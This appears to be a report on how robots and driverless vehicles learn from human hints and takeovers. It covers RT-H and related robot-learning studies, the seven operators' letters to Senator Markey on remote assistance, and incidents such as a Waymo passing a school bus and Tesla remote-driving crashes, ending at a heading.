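A hint is useful as training data only if it addresses something the machine represents separately from its movements. *Yell At Your Robot* (2024) therefore uses two policies, an upper one that chooses a short instruction in words and a lower one that turns the instruction into motion. When a person sees a mistake, they say what the robot should do instead, and the lower policy does it at once. The system later trains the upper policy on these corrections. On three long tasks, a two-armed robot's success rate was 20% higher than with the original policy, with spoken corrections as the only added human input.

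The same experiment showed the limits of verbal correction. With a person correcting it live, the robot in effect had a nearly perfect upper policy, yet it still failed quite often and did only slightly better than the retrained robot working alone. The remaining failures came from the lower policy, which couldn't carry out some instructions well enough, so more instructions would not have helped. A vehicle that picks the right gap but can't merge smoothly has the same problem, and a takeover could at least demonstrate the merge.

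*Robots That Ask For Help* (2023) presents KnowNo, a system that decides when a robot should ask a person for help. A language model proposes several next steps and assigns each a confidence. A statistical method called conformal prediction then discards the steps that fall below a cut-off, which is set using past examples with known answers so that the right option is kept in, say, 90% of cases. The robot acts if one option remains and asks if several do. For example, a robot told to put "the bowl" in the microwave might be left with a metal bowl and a plastic one, and would ask which the person meant.

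Each question of this kind produces a training record of the options, the confidence in each and the person's choice. But the 90% figure holds only if new situations resemble the past examples, which edge cases by definition do not. A driving company using this method would need to keep adding recent questions to its examples. It would also need to label some scenes where the vehicle did not ask, or it would never learn how often the vehicle was confidently wrong.

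### RT-H: language corrections compared with teleoperated ones

In *RT-H*, Belkhale, Ding and colleagues (2024) trained one robot on language corrections and another on takeovers, then measured both on the same tasks. RT-H, a network from Google DeepMind, first uses the camera image and the task, such as "close the pistachio jar", to predict a short phrase describing the next movement, such as "move arm forward" or "rotate arm right". It then uses the image, the task and the phrase to produce the exact motion.

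Training required phrases describing the movements in 100,000 recorded demonstrations. People writing these phrases often misjudged where one movement ended or which way the arm was going, so the researchers generated them automatically from the arm's recorded motion. If the arm was mostly moving forward while starting to close its gripper, the phrase became "move arm forward and close gripper". This method produced more than 2,500 different phrases.

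A person corrects the robot by typing a phrase to replace the predicted one. The network still sets how far and how fast the arm moves, so "move arm left" centres a packet over a bowl in one task and fits a lid onto a jar in another. To learn from the correction, the system retrains only the first stage, which predicts the phrase. This assumes that the second stage can already carry out the phrase.

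For comparison, the researchers used RT-2, an earlier network of the same size that goes straight from image and task to motion. People corrected RT-2 by taking over the arm with virtual-reality controllers, and the researchers retrained it with Mandlekar and colleagues' weighting method. Each network received 30 successful corrected episodes for each of eight tasks, which included opening and closing a jar, moving bowls and pulling a napkin from a dispenser. The researchers then ran each network ten times per task, without help:

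| Network and corrections | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| RT-H, training on the phrases | 40% | 63% |
| RT-H, training on the phrases and the resulting motions | 40% | about 49% |
| RT-2, training on takeovers | 25% | 13% |

Language corrections raised success by 23 percentage points, while takeovers lowered it by 12. If the 80 trials per network are treated as independent, the 95% confidence interval for this 35-point gap is about 16 to 54 points. Chance variation in the trials is therefore unlikely to explain the gap, although eight tasks are a small sample of what robots do.

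Belkhale and colleagues suggest that the takeovers did harm because the person's motions differed too much from those in the original training data. Thirty episodes disturbed the network without being enough to teach it something new. With a language correction, the network itself produces the motion, so only the choice of phrase is new. This explanation fits the middle row of the table, where training on the motions as well as the phrases gave a smaller gain because the robot copied its own imperfect movements. For instance, it almost stopped moving after gripping the jar lid.

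The comparison has a serious confound because RT-H and RT-2 are different networks with different starting points, and the people correcting them saw different mistakes. The researchers allow for this by comparing changes instead of final scores, but the change can also depend on the starting point. A network that fails three times in four may need more than 30 corrections per task before they help. The middle row does not solve the problem, since its motions came from the robot, not from a person's hands. A cleaner experiment would test both kinds of correction on RT-H.

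Mandlekar and colleagues' results also show that takeovers don't usually make a robot worse. The same weighting method raised their threading robot from 58% to 84% in its first round. Their network was small and had learned from only 30 demonstrations, so new data amounting to a third of the original could change it substantially. RT-2 has 55 billion parameters and had already learned from 100,000 demonstrations. The most likely explanation for the two results is that a small number of takeovers is a poor way to adjust a very large network, at least with this training method and a single round. This still matters for driving because large fleets use large networks.

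After training on language corrections, RT-H got worse at placing an oatmeal packet in a bowl. It usually grasped the packet and then kept predicting "close gripper", probably because the corrections contained that phrase too often. The fault was easy to diagnose because the phrase appeared on the screen. Correcting by language can also be slower than taking over if the robot keeps overshooting. The experiment used the same number of episodes for both methods but did not compare how long people spent on them.

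"Move arm left" is also a much more detailed hint than "the right lane is closed". It directs the next movement, and the person updates it at regular intervals, so it is close to takeover. RT-H supports the idea that corrections are easier to learn when they change a decision and leave the motion to the machine. It doesn't test whether a fact about the scene teaches a machine equally well.

### Adding the machine's own results

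By 2025, researchers were training large neural networks that control robots on the robots' unassisted attempts as well as on human help. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$*, describe a network from the company Physical Intelligence that folds laundry, makes espresso and assembles boxes. People label each attempt as a success or a failure, and sometimes take over to correct the robot. A second network learns to estimate how many steps remain until success, so researchers can grade individual actions.

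Suppose the estimated number of steps remaining falls from 200 to 120 after the robot takes 50 steps. The robot has made 80 steps' worth of progress in 50, so its actions score +30. If the estimate had fallen only to 180, they would score −30. The system labels each action "good" if its score passes a threshold for the task and "bad" otherwise, and the robot's network trains on both kinds of action along with their labels. When the robot works, the network receives the "good" label as an input and produces the kind of action that had that label in training.

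The system marks every correction a human makes during a takeover as good, whatever its score. Amin and colleagues say this is reasonable if experts always correct well. They also acknowledge that even experts vary in quality, that taking over disrupts the task, and that corrections can't improve subtle qualities such as speed. They therefore use takeovers to fix large mistakes and rely on the robot's own attempts for the rest. If network delay made a remote driver weave during a takeover, the system would mark the weaving as good driving.

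For box assembly, each of two rounds used 600 unassisted attempts and 360 with takeovers. The final network folded and labelled boxes within the ten-minute limit about 90% of the time, and it completed twice as many boxes per hour as before. Output fell after the first round and rose only after the second, so results from a single round, as in the RT-H experiment, can be misleading.

The box result doesn't show how much the takeovers contributed, because every version used them. The robot did well without takeovers on easier tasks. Its success at folding T-shirts and shorts rose above 90% after one round of 300 unassisted attempts. In a separate test, after two rounds of 600 attempts, it folded a shirt with the collar facing up 97% of the time. Labeling attempts as successes or failures may therefore take less human effort than either kind of help when failure is harmless, as it is in folding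 shirts. A vehicle on a public road can't learn to merge by failing at it, so driving companies would have to make most such attempts in simulation.

Several 2026 projects refine hints or takeovers, or combine the two. *ReF-HIL* (2026) learns from takeovers by focusing on the network that scores actions and shaping the scores around what the person did. It compares this method with HG-DAgger, HIL-SERL and one other method on five real tasks, starting from 20 demonstrations each. *Sharing Corrections across Tasks* (2026) studies whether a second network can learn to edit a robot's actions and apply the edits to other tasks. One control gives the editing network the wrong instruction while the robot keeps the right one, to check whether the edit depends on the task.

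*A Few Words Go a Long Way* (2026) tests whether a one-sentence correction can help a robot with more than one task. A correction such as "grasp the cup from the top" changes a written skill file, from which the system generates a new program for the robot. Each participant completes six conditions, with and without corrections and saved skills, to measure whether advice about standing a cup upright also helps with a box. An engineer can read the skill file and delete a bad entry, which is much harder once a correction has changed a network's weights.

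*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) combines hints with demonstrations. People typed corrections to teach a robot preferences such as keeping coffee away from electronics. The researchers then trained a physical arm, using those sentences to identify what mattered and expert demonstrations to show how to move accordingly. A driving company could similarly ask remote drivers to state in a few words why they took over. This would supply the missing reason and take only a few seconds per takeover.

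### Giving a hint to an end-to-end network

An end-to-end network turns camera images into motion without separate modules for perception and planning, so it may have no object list or planned paths for a hint to change. One solution, used in RT-H, is to give the network text along with the image and let a person replace that text while the robot is working.

Before the network from Physical Intelligence generates a motion, it writes a short description of the next subtask, such as "pick up the coffee cup", and the motion depends on that description as well as on the images. The good-or-bad mark is also text. In principle, a person could overwrite the description in the same way as an RT-H phrase, though Amin and colleagues use it for the network's own decisions.

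A driving network could accept "the right lane is closed" in the same way, but engineers would first have to train it on many recordings that pair such text with the corresponding driving. A network trained only on images would not respond reliably to the words. As with RT-H, engineers could generate much of the text automatically. For example, a recording of a car moving left before a row of cones could later be labeled "right lane closed".

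RT-H performed much worse when Belkhale and colleagues replaced the phrases with arbitrary numbers. Unlike the numbers, phrases such as "move arm forward" and "move arm forward and left" share words and meaning, which helps the network apply what it learns about one to the other. A menu of well-worded answers may therefore train a robot better than numbered buttons.

Text can help a network even without retraining. *What Can One Sentence Fix?* (2026) examines which failures a minimal language correction can repair when the network's weights stay frozen. In a fleet, such a correction would work like an ordinary hint. It would solve one vehicle's immediate problem, but the next vehicle to face that problem would need the same sentence again.

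The refusal check is harder to reproduce without an object list to compare the hint with. RT-H followed phrases that made no sense for the task, including one that moved the arm away from the jar it was supposed to close. The RT-H paper presents this as flexibility, and it is useful when the person is right. On the road, a network that followed instructions as readily would also follow a wrong one. Engineers could train it on wrong hints paired with correct refusals, or keep a separate detector to check the resulting path for obstacles.

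### What driving companies state about training

Aurora told Senator Markey in a letter that it records every assistance session from the moment a specialist opens the software, and reviews the recordings for "product enhancements" and changes to internal policy. It doesn't specify whether the product is the driving software, the specialists' screens or both. Aurora also doesn't mention training the driving software on specialists' answers, but Markey had asked how the company logs and reviews sessions for safety, so it had no particular reason to discuss training.

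Besides teaching the truck to handle more situations without human help, the sessions could help train the check that determines whether it refuses a suggestion. Aurora's trucks can decline suggestions, so some presumably go unused. May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, wrote in March 2026 that its system can reject, adjust or delay what a remote agent suggests. Each rejection could become a training example for the refusal check if someone later works out whether the suggestion should have been rejected. Without that review, a company that trained on its agents' answers would also train the vehicle on their mistakes.

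A company's requests for help could fall whether or not it trains on its assistance sessions. Motional's engineers, for example, could have reduced the share of requests about static obstacles by training on assistance data, training on ordinary driving data or rewriting the planner. To isolate the effect of the assistance sessions, a company would have to train two versions of its software, one with the sessions and one without, and compare how often each requests help on the same roads.

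## What companies disclose about their fleets

Outsiders can't see whether a fleet's requests for help are falling, so they mostly have to rely on each company's description of its own design. The fullest set of descriptions comes from replies to 14 questions that Senator Edward Markey sent to seven American operators on 3 February 2026. All seven replied between 17 February and 26 March.

The replies come from interested parties. Waymo's head of operations signed its letter, while lawyers and government-relations or policy staff signed the other six. Markey also has an interest. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) released his findings and announced that he would soon introduce a bill on remote operators' locations and qualifications, network delay and reporting. In a letter of 31 March, Markey (2026) also urged the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road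 safety regulator, to investigate. The companies' letters deserve more trust when they state a definite limit, such as a maximum speed, than when they describe how well a safeguard works, because a single incident could show that a stated limit is false.

### Waymo

According to Waymo's letter, when a car requests help, software matches the request to an available agent certified for that type of task. The tasks range from checking whether the cabin is clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle. The car uses or rejects the agent's reply, and the agent returns to a pool to wait for a request from any vehicle.

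Waymo puts the average time from request to reply at "a matter of seconds", including transmission and the agent's thinking time. That could mean five seconds, in which a car at 30 mph covers 67 metres, or fifty, in which it covers 670. The difference determines whether the car can keep moving while it waits. If, as Waymo states, the car resolves most requests before an agent replies, those that agents answer are probably harder than average.

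Waymo gives one example of a car checking an agent's suggestion before following it. In a 2024 video from the company, an agent suggests a route, and the car delays taking it because a cyclist is about to enter the same space. Waymo writes that it validates this behaviour in every software release. The letter doesn't give the number of bad suggestions in the tests or the share that the car rejects.

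In February 2026, Waymo reported 70 agents on duty and 3,000 vehicles, which works out to roughly 43 vehicles per agent, although its letter lists operator-to-vehicle ratios among the details it considers too sensitive to release. The total number of agents must be several times higher than 70, because keeping 70 positions filled around the clock takes 11,760 hours a week, the work of about 300 people at 40 hours each.

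Half of the agents work in two cities in the Philippines, and the rest work in Arizona and Michigan. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* reports that Waymo's chief safety officer revealed the Philippine operation when questioned at a Senate hearing. A senior team based entirely in the United States handles collisions, police and towing. Its members are included in the 70, so fewer than 70 people are free to answer ordinary questions.

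Waymo argues that the network affects latency more than physical distance does, citing its two American sites, which have the same latency despite being more than 1,000 miles apart. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey responds that the overseas median of 250 milliseconds is two-thirds higher than the American median of 150. That 100-millisecond difference is much smaller than the seconds an agent takes to answer.

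Agents' knowledge of American road rules matters more, since a refusal check is least likely to catch a bad hint when the agent has misread a sign or a rule. Waymo's overseas agents must hold a Philippine driving licence and pass training on local road rules, but they don't need an American licence. None of the other six companies has a comparable policy. A licence is only a rough measure of road knowledge. Waymo already scores its agents on correctness, so it could get better evidence by comparing error rates at its American and Philippine centres.

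The fleet has grown since those figures came out. DiMauro (2026), in *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*, reported in October that Waymo had about 4,000 vehicles and planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027. The company also wants 8,000 by the end of 2026, according to Stumpf (2026), in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*. The only staffing figure dates from February, but it gives a rough guide to what growth would require:

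| Fleet | Agents on duty at February's ratio | Vehicles per agent if only 70 are on duty |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 (February 2026) | 70 | 43 |
| 4,000 (October 2026) | 93 | 57 |
| 8,000 (target for end of 2026) | 187 | 114 |
| 20,000 (target for end of 2027) | 467 | 286 |

Waymo expects to need fewer agents than the middle column shows, because better software has "materially reduced" the number of requests per mile. To run 20,000 vehicles with 70 agents on duty, it would have to cut the average agent time per vehicle by 85%. Even then, a power outage would leave many more cars waiting at once than in 2025, with the same number of people to help them.

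### Waymo's 2 mph tool

Waymo says it has never used remote driving, but it has built a tool for a car that has stopped in a traffic lane next to the shoulder of a high-speed road. The tool lets a specially trained American agent prompt the car to move forward a short distance at 2 mph, at fixed steering angles, until it is out of the lane. As of February 2026, nobody had used the tool outside training.

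The tool falls between a hint and a takeover, because the agent would start the movement, as in a takeover, but would not continuously steer or set the speed. It is unclear from the letter whether the car would stop or reject the command if something were in the way. Delay would matter little, because a car at 2 mph moves only 27 centimetres during a 300-millisecond round trip.

A car that stops in a motorway lane may meet the formal definition of a minimal risk condition, but its passengers are still in danger. If the car can't work out how to leave the lane, it may also reject every hint. A company that relies on hints must then either wait for someone to arrive by road or let a remote operator move the car a few metres.

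### Tesla

Tesla is the only one of the seven companies that lets a remote operator drive. Tesla's letter describes the help available to its robotaxis in Austin, which runs from advice to direct control:

1. The vehicle or a rider requests help, and internal software assigns an operator. Operators can't connect to a vehicle whenever they like.
2. The operator gives the vehicle advice, or changes its destination or waypoints.
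3. The operator sends a single command, such as a system reboot or a short, slow nudge forwards or backwards.
4. When every other option has failed, the operator takes direct control.

Tesla says that direct control is the last step but doesn't give the order of the earlier ones. Besides the 2 mph limit for taking control and the 10 mph cap afterwards, the automated driving system must grant the operator access. The software also limits acceleration, and it checks the connection and the vehicle's condition before accepting commands. Tesla says elsewhere in the letter that the vehicle must be stationary when direct input starts. The 2 mph figure may allow for small errors in measuring a standstill, but Tesla doesn't explain the difference.

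Tesla says it allows takeover so that it can promptly move a vehicle in a "compromising position" without waiting for a first responder or a Tesla employee to recover it. The other companies send people in this situation. Motional may dispatch field staff, and Waymo has a roadside team that can retrieve a car manually. Takeover therefore saves recovery time, which can be considerable if the car is blocking a street, but each takeover carries a chance of a mistake. Tesla doesn't publish how much time takeovers save or how often they involve mistakes.

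The limits reduce the danger. A car at 10 mph has one-ninth of the kinetic energy it has at 30 mph, and an operator who starts from a standstill has time to look around first. Low speed is less help in judging a narrow gap on a video screen, and cars that need rescuing are often in tight places.

Tesla gave Markey no latency figures. It has the strongest reason of the seven companies to publish them, because only its operators have to steer with a delay. Its letter also leaves out Markey's question about crashes and near misses in which remote assistance played a part. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla remote operators keep crashing its 'Robotaxis,' data shows*, counts five crashes with a remote operator driving, two of which happened before Tesla wrote the letter.

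The forward or reverse nudge in step 3 falls between a hint and a takeover because the operator commands a movement, but only a short one. Waymo's 2 mph tool is similar, but Waymo reserves it for rare emergencies, while Tesla lists the nudge among its ordinary commands.

### Five companies that offer only hints

The other five companies describe similar designs. The latency figures below come from Markey's report and the rest from the letters.

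| Company | What remote staff can do | One-way latency | Location | If the link fails or nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zoox | Assess the scene or suggest a path | 333 ms at worst | Several US centres | The vehicle can pull over by itself |
| May Mobility | Suggest a driving choice or approve one the vehicle proposes | 100–140 ms, 500 ms at worst | Ann Arbor, Michigan | No fallback described; the system blocks expired commands |
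| Aurora | Give information or advice | Not disclosed | Coppell, Texas, and Pittsburgh, Pennsylvania | The truck makes a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway |
| Nuro | Give limited, structured input | 200 ms | US centres, cities not named | The vehicle comes to a safe state |
| Motional | Approve the vehicle's plan or suggest another path | 300 ms to the agent, 80 ms back | Las Vegas, Nevada | The vehicle makes a controlled stop |

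All five companies rule out remote driving, some more firmly than others. Aurora writes that its system does not allow remote control of the steering, brakes or accelerator. May Mobility's agents have no access to those controls, Motional's system cannot give up driving authority, and Zoox writes that its staff cannot drive the vehicle remotely. Nuro writes only that its assistants "do not directly drive vehicles", which could describe either a technical limit or a rule for staff. An inspector could confirm a technical limit by examining the software, but a rule depends on staff following it, and the company can change it quickly.

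Leaving out remote control also improves security. Aurora points out that someone who broke into its system could not drive a truck remotely. An intruder could presumably still send bad suggestions, so the truck's check for refusing suggestions would have to catch deliberate attacks as well as mistakes.

All the companies say their vehicles reject unsafe advice, but only Waymo and Motional describe a specific case. Waymo's car waited for a cyclist, and Motional writes that its vehicle will not proceed if it detects an object in the planned path. Both examples involve something physical that the sensors can detect. None of the seven letters describes a vehicle rejecting a hint because the person misread a sign, a signal or a traffic rule, which is the kind of mistake that is hardest for a refusal check to catch.

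Motional's vehicles send a proposed plan with their requests for help, and the agent can approve it. May Mobility's agents can also approve the vehicle's proposals. Approving a proposal is quick but encourages automation bias. Neither company reports how often its agents reject a proposal.

Markey's office presents the range of latencies as a safety problem. It cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, and acknowledges that no research has set a similar limit for remote assistance. The warning applies to Tesla but much less to the other companies, whose staff do not help vehicles avoid collisions. A single latency figure can also mislead. At Motional, information takes almost four times as long to reach the agent as to return, probably because video is much larger than a short reply. For hints, the total time until the vehicle gets an answer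 matters more than the delay in either direction, and none of the companies gives a precise figure for it.

Several companies cite their vehicles' fallbacks as proof that the vehicles are safe without remote help. Markey's office replies that this assumes a vehicle can get off the road without guidance. The objection is reasonable, because a vehicle that can't find a way past an obstacle may also struggle to find a way to the kerb. Motional concedes that remote help sometimes fails, in which case the vehicle stays where it is and field staff may have to go to it.

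Zoox says it monitors how busy its remote staff are and, to avoid overload, can bring in more people, transfer sessions to another centre or reduce the number of robotaxis available for rides. Taking vehicles out of service limits new requests for help, so it would work well when demand builds up through an evening but less well in a sudden power cut.

### Shifts and training data

The companies' working hours differ more than their designs do. Aurora's specialists work 12-hour day or night shifts, three or four days in a row. May Mobility's agents work 7.75-hour shifts and must take a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. Tesla's operators typically spend 7.5 hours in their seats. The letters contain no data on errors by time of day or hour of shift, so they can't show whether Aurora's longer shifts lead to more mistakes. Working conditions may also matter, since a quiet highway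 at night may tire a specialist differently from a busy city at noon.

Motional explains most clearly how human help can be used for training. It writes that plans its staff have reviewed, combined with data from the vehicle, "can become high-confidence training data" and reduce the need for help across the fleet. The robot-arm experiments support using hints this way, but Motional doesn't report how much the training has reduced the need for help.

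May Mobility adds every proposal from its agents to the vehicle's log, but after the session ends it does not keep the raw data it streamed to them. A log of proposals is of limited use for training unless the vehicle separately stores its sensor data from the same time. The company also recreates badly handled sessions in simulation to train its agents.

### A warehouse arm and a home robot

Companies use both hints and takeovers away from the road. Plus One Robotics, a Texas company, makes vision software for robot arms that sort parcels. When the software can't detect where one item in a pile ends and the next begins, it sends an image to a remote worker, whom the company calls a crew chief. The worker marks where the arm should grasp, and the arm then moves on its own.

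Plus One advertises that one crew chief can support up to 50 robots. If 50 arms each made 1,000 picks an hour, they would make 50,000 in total. A worker who takes five seconds per answer can give 720 answers an hour, enough for at most about 1.4% of those picks. Hints are easier to use in a warehouse than on a road because an arm can wait safely for its answer and a wrong grasp usually results only in a dropped parcel.

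1X offers takeover for NEO, a humanoid home robot it put on sale in October 2025. If NEO doesn't know how to do a chore, the owner can schedule a session in which a 1X employee guides it remotely. 1X presents these sessions as a way to finish the chore while teaching the robot.

Takeover suits a chore whose movements the robot has never learned, but it occupies an employee for the whole chore and lets that person see inside the home. Scheduling solves part of the staffing problem, since laundry can wait until someone is free, but a taxi stuck in traffic needs help right away.

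### What the missing rates would show

Markey asked each company how often remote sessions occur, per mile or per trip, and what share of them change the vehicle's driving plan. All seven withheld both figures. Waymo called them trade secrets. May Mobility argued that companies measure them differently, so comparisons could mislead. Aurora said only that the frequency varies, and Tesla did not answer the question.

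Waymo also argues, and is partly right, that the raw number of requests is a poor guide to performance. Suppose a fleet sends 100 requests. The cars resolve 80 before anyone replies, and ten of the others are about the state of the cabin. Of the remaining ten, five confirm what the car was already going to do and five change its plan. The company could truthfully report 100 requests or five changes of plan. An answer to Markey's second question would have separated the two figures, so Waymo's objection is a reason to publish both.

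Without knowing how often vehicles request help, outsiders can't calculate how many unsafe acts per mile result from hints, even if they learn how often hints are wrong. They also can't estimate how many staff a fleet needs in a power cut. Tesla's public figures don't include the number of takeovers. Five crashes would be a rate of 5% if there were 100 takeovers and 0.05% if there were 10,000, and the public figures are consistent with either.

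Without totals, it is also hard to tell whether a fleet is improving. At Motional, for example, the share of remote interactions involving static obstacles fell from about 90% to 6%. Suppose Motional began with 100 interactions a week, 90 of them involving static obstacles. The total would have fallen to about 11 if the other ten stayed the same, but risen to 1,500 if the 90 did. The first case is far more plausible, since Motional credits better software, but the published percentages don't rule out the second.

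The companies already collect much of the data for these calculations. Waymo tracks requests by city and time of day and measures how long its agents take. May Mobility regularly searches a database of its remote interactions, and Motional records how long each request takes to connect and resolve. Publishing an annual average would therefore take little work. Detailed figures for each city might show competitors where a company's software is weak, but a national average would reveal much less.

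Markey's office treats frequent help as a sign that vehicles are less autonomous than companies suggest. The frequency of requests reflects how much work people do, but it is a poor measure of safety. A car that requests help whenever it is slightly unsure may be safer than one that rarely does and guesses instead. If regulators judged companies on the request rate alone, companies could improve their scores by making their vehicles request help less often. The rate would be more useful alongside the number of wrong hints, unsafe acts and blocked roads.

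### Cruise's figures from 2023

Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, once gave the kind of figures that Markey's seven companies withheld. In November 2023, after Cruise had stopped its driverless service, its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, responded publicly to claims that the cars depended on remote staff. He said the cars were under remote assistance 2–4% of the time on average in complex urban areas, and that reducing that share much further would save little, according to a CNBC report quoted in Slashdot's *Cruise Confirms Robotaxis Rely On Human Assistance Every Four To Five Miles*. Cruise had one assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless vehicles, according to The Truth About Cars' *Shocker*.

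At an assumed average speed of 12 mph, a car takes about 22 minutes to drive 4.5 miles. If it receives assistance for 2–4% of that time, each session lasts roughly half a minute to a minute. An assistant responsible for 15 to 20 cars would be busy between 30% and 80% of the time, which leaves some room for requests that arrive together. It is unclear how often people actually gave help, because Vogt said the intervals reported in the press counted requests and he did not publish a figure for help given.

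Waymo's public figures aren't enough to tell whether its cars need less help than Cruise's did. Its 70 agents provide 11,760 hours of duty a week, and its fleet was driving about four million miles a week in February 2026, which gives at most 10.6 seconds of agent time per mile. Cruise's 2–4% works out at 6 to 12 seconds per mile at the same assumed speed. Waymo's true figure must be below its maximum, since agents wait between requests and some deal with towing and police. It could be a tenth of the maximum or more than half of it. If Waymo published its request rate and average handling time, readers could calculate the figure.

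## What incident records show

Since the companies publish no rates, outsiders learn how remote help fails mainly from single incidents that reached a regulator or a camera. One incident can't show how often a design fails, but it can show at which point it failed. A hint depends on five links:

- Request: the vehicle has to notice that it needs help.
- Connection: the network has to carry the request and the reply.
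- Queue: someone has to be free to answer in time.
- Person: whoever answers has to read the scene correctly.
- Refusal check: the vehicle has to catch a wrong answer before acting on it.

A takeover depends on the first four and, in place of the fifth, on whatever limits the vehicle's software puts on the driver's commands.

### Wrong answers to Waymo's cars

In the earliest case, a car got stuck but was not in obvious danger. *Waymo driverless stuck traffic roadside assistance video*, a copy of a May 2021 article from The Verge, describes a passenger's ride in a Waymo that needed to turn right into a lane blocked by orange cones. The car requested help, and the remote specialist "provided incorrect guidance", in Waymo's words. The car then had trouble resuming its route, and a roadside crew had to finish the trip. The specialist made a mistake, but Waymo's statement doesn't show whether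 the refusal check also failed by accepting the guidance, or worked by rejecting it and leaving the car where it was.

In January 2024, a wrong answer led a car to enter a San Francisco junction against a red light. According to the crash report that Waymo filed and NHTSA (2024) published, the car had been waiting at the junction, and it braked to a stop when it detected a moped crossing from the side. The moped's rider also braked, fell on the wet road and slid to a halt in front of the car. There was no contact, and nobody reported an injury.

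The federal report doesn't mention a remote worker. *Waymo Runs A Red Light And The Difference Between Humans And Robots*, an article by Templeton first published by Forbes in 2024, says the car requested help because of construction at the junction, and the remote operator didn't notice the red light and told it to go. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, Koopman describes the same mishap slightly differently, as a case of a person telling the car what colour the light was.

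The difference affects what the refusal check could have done. If the operator only told the car to proceed past the construction, the car should still have compared that instruction with its own view of the light. If the operator told the car that the light was green, that answer replaced the detection the check would have relied on. In both accounts, the car followed an instruction to break a traffic rule and then braked by itself for a moped, which is the pattern the error calculation predicted.

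Templeton classes the incident as a human driving error, not a robotic one. This is fair to the driving software, but Waymo also designed a system that let one person's mistake send a car through a red light, and Templeton acknowledges that the remote assistance design might be at fault. He reports that Waymo temporarily kept its cars away from the junction, remapped it and gave its remote operators more training, but none of these remedies changes how a car checks a remote operator's answer.

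Two years later, a similar failure happened beside a school bus. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, is still working on the case, but its preliminary account is the most detailed public record of a hint going wrong. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the events of 12 January 2026 in Austin, Texas, ran as follows:

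1. At about 7:55 a.m., in clear daylight, a westbound school bus stopped to pick up pupils on a road with no central divider. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out.
2. An empty Waymo coming the other way stopped. It was the first vehicle to do so.
3. Three other vehicles passed the bus in the lane next to it.
4. The Waymo sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?"
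5. Another vehicle passed the bus, travelling in the lane beside the Waymo.
6. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".
7. The Waymo drove past the bus with the stop arms still out, and the vehicle behind it followed.

Nobody was hurt. The car stopped and asked the right question, and the connection and queue delivered it to a person, though the NTSB doesn't report how long it waited. The person gave the wrong answer, and the refusal check either accepted it or did not test it.

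According to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators*, much of the concern in Congress about remote assistance has focused on staff who work far away, including Waymo's agents in the Philippines. In this incident, the agent who answered was in Michigan, and network delay can't explain the mistake because the car was standing still. Knowledge of Texas law also mattered little, because the agent had to answer a question about what the video showed and did not need to know what a driver must do about it. Moving every agent to the United States would therefore not remove this kind of mistake, though the case doesn't show that agents in the Philippines would answer as well as those in Michigan.

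NTSB has not yet explained why the agent answered no. The wording may have contributed, because it combined two questions, whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were on, and "no" could answer either. The four vehicles that had already driven past may also have made it look as if no stop was required. Automation bias is an unlikely explanation, since the agent's answer contradicted the car's assessment. The car had stopped, and its question suggested that it had correctly detected a possible loading bus.

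A check for obstacles can't catch this kind of mistake, but the software could weigh the agent's answer against the car's own estimate. Suppose the software put the chance of active signals at 90% and agents got such questions wrong one time in 100. After a "No", the chance that the signals are active would still be about 8%, which is far too high when waiting takes a minute or so and a wrong answer may kill a child. If a second agent independently gave the same answer, the chance would fall to about 0.1%. The real improvement would be smaller, because two people looking at the same unclear video may make the same mistake. The car could also keep looking at the bus after receiving the answer and stop again if it saw a stop arm.

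The incident also shows the limits of fixing the driving software alone. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation into Waymos passing school buses, and on 10 December Waymo notified the agency of a recall to update the software on 3,067 vehicles. A month later, this car correctly stopped for the bus, but a person undid that decision. Austin's school district has reported several other incidents, including one on 14 January that involved a bus on a special-needs route. NTSB has not attributed those to remote agents, so they may not all have had the same cause.

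### Three crashes under remote control

Tesla's own narratives describe the first three of the five crashes that Lambert counts with a remote operator driving.

In July 2025, a Tesla in Austin stopped at the right-hand side of a street and would not move forward, so the safety monitor in the car requested help. According to Tesla's narrative, the remote operator took control and turned left towards the opposite side of the street (reprinted in shortened form in Alvarez, 2026, *Tesla's Robotaxi crashes in Austin from July 2025 to March 2026*). The car went up a kerb and hit a metal fence at 8 mph. *Tesla Reveals New Details About Robotaxi Crashes* reports that the safety monitor had minor injuries but did not go to hospital.

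The second crash happened in Austin in January 2026. According to the narrative published by NHTSA (2026), the safety monitor requested help with navigation, and the operator took over once the car had stopped. The operator drove straight ahead and hit a temporary barricade at a construction site at about 9 mph, scraping the left front wing and tyre.

The third was in Houston in May 2026, with nobody in the car. The car had stopped on a dead-end residential road. According to a separate NHTSA report (2026), it went onto a grassy slope while a remote operator was getting it out, then hit a hidden tree stump at 2 mph.

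The request, connection and queue worked in all three cases, and the failure came while the operator was driving. The cause is not clear from the narratives. In the first crash, the operator may have confused the controls, misjudged the width of the street on a screen or steered too far because the video was late. A car at 8 mph travels 1.8 metres in half a second, but Tesla has not published its video delay, so there is no way to judge how much the delay contributed. The Houston stump was hidden, and a driver sitting in the car might have hit it too.

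The recorded speeds are all consistent with Tesla's 10 mph cap on remote driving. The cap probably kept the damage small, but the operators still hit things. Shared control might have prevented at least the collisions with the fence and the barricade, since both are solid objects that a vehicle's sensors should detect. Either Tesla's software does not block a remote driver's commands in such cases or the block failed.

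A hint design would probably have avoided the same two crashes. If an operator had suggested a path through a fence, a car that was still checking for obstacles should have refused it. But the first car was already refusing to move, and a hint might not have changed that. Someone would then have had to drive it from inside. The company could have arranged that easily while it still had a monitor in the car, but it's harder now that some of its cars run empty. A car might have hit the hidden stump under either design.

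### The San Francisco power cut

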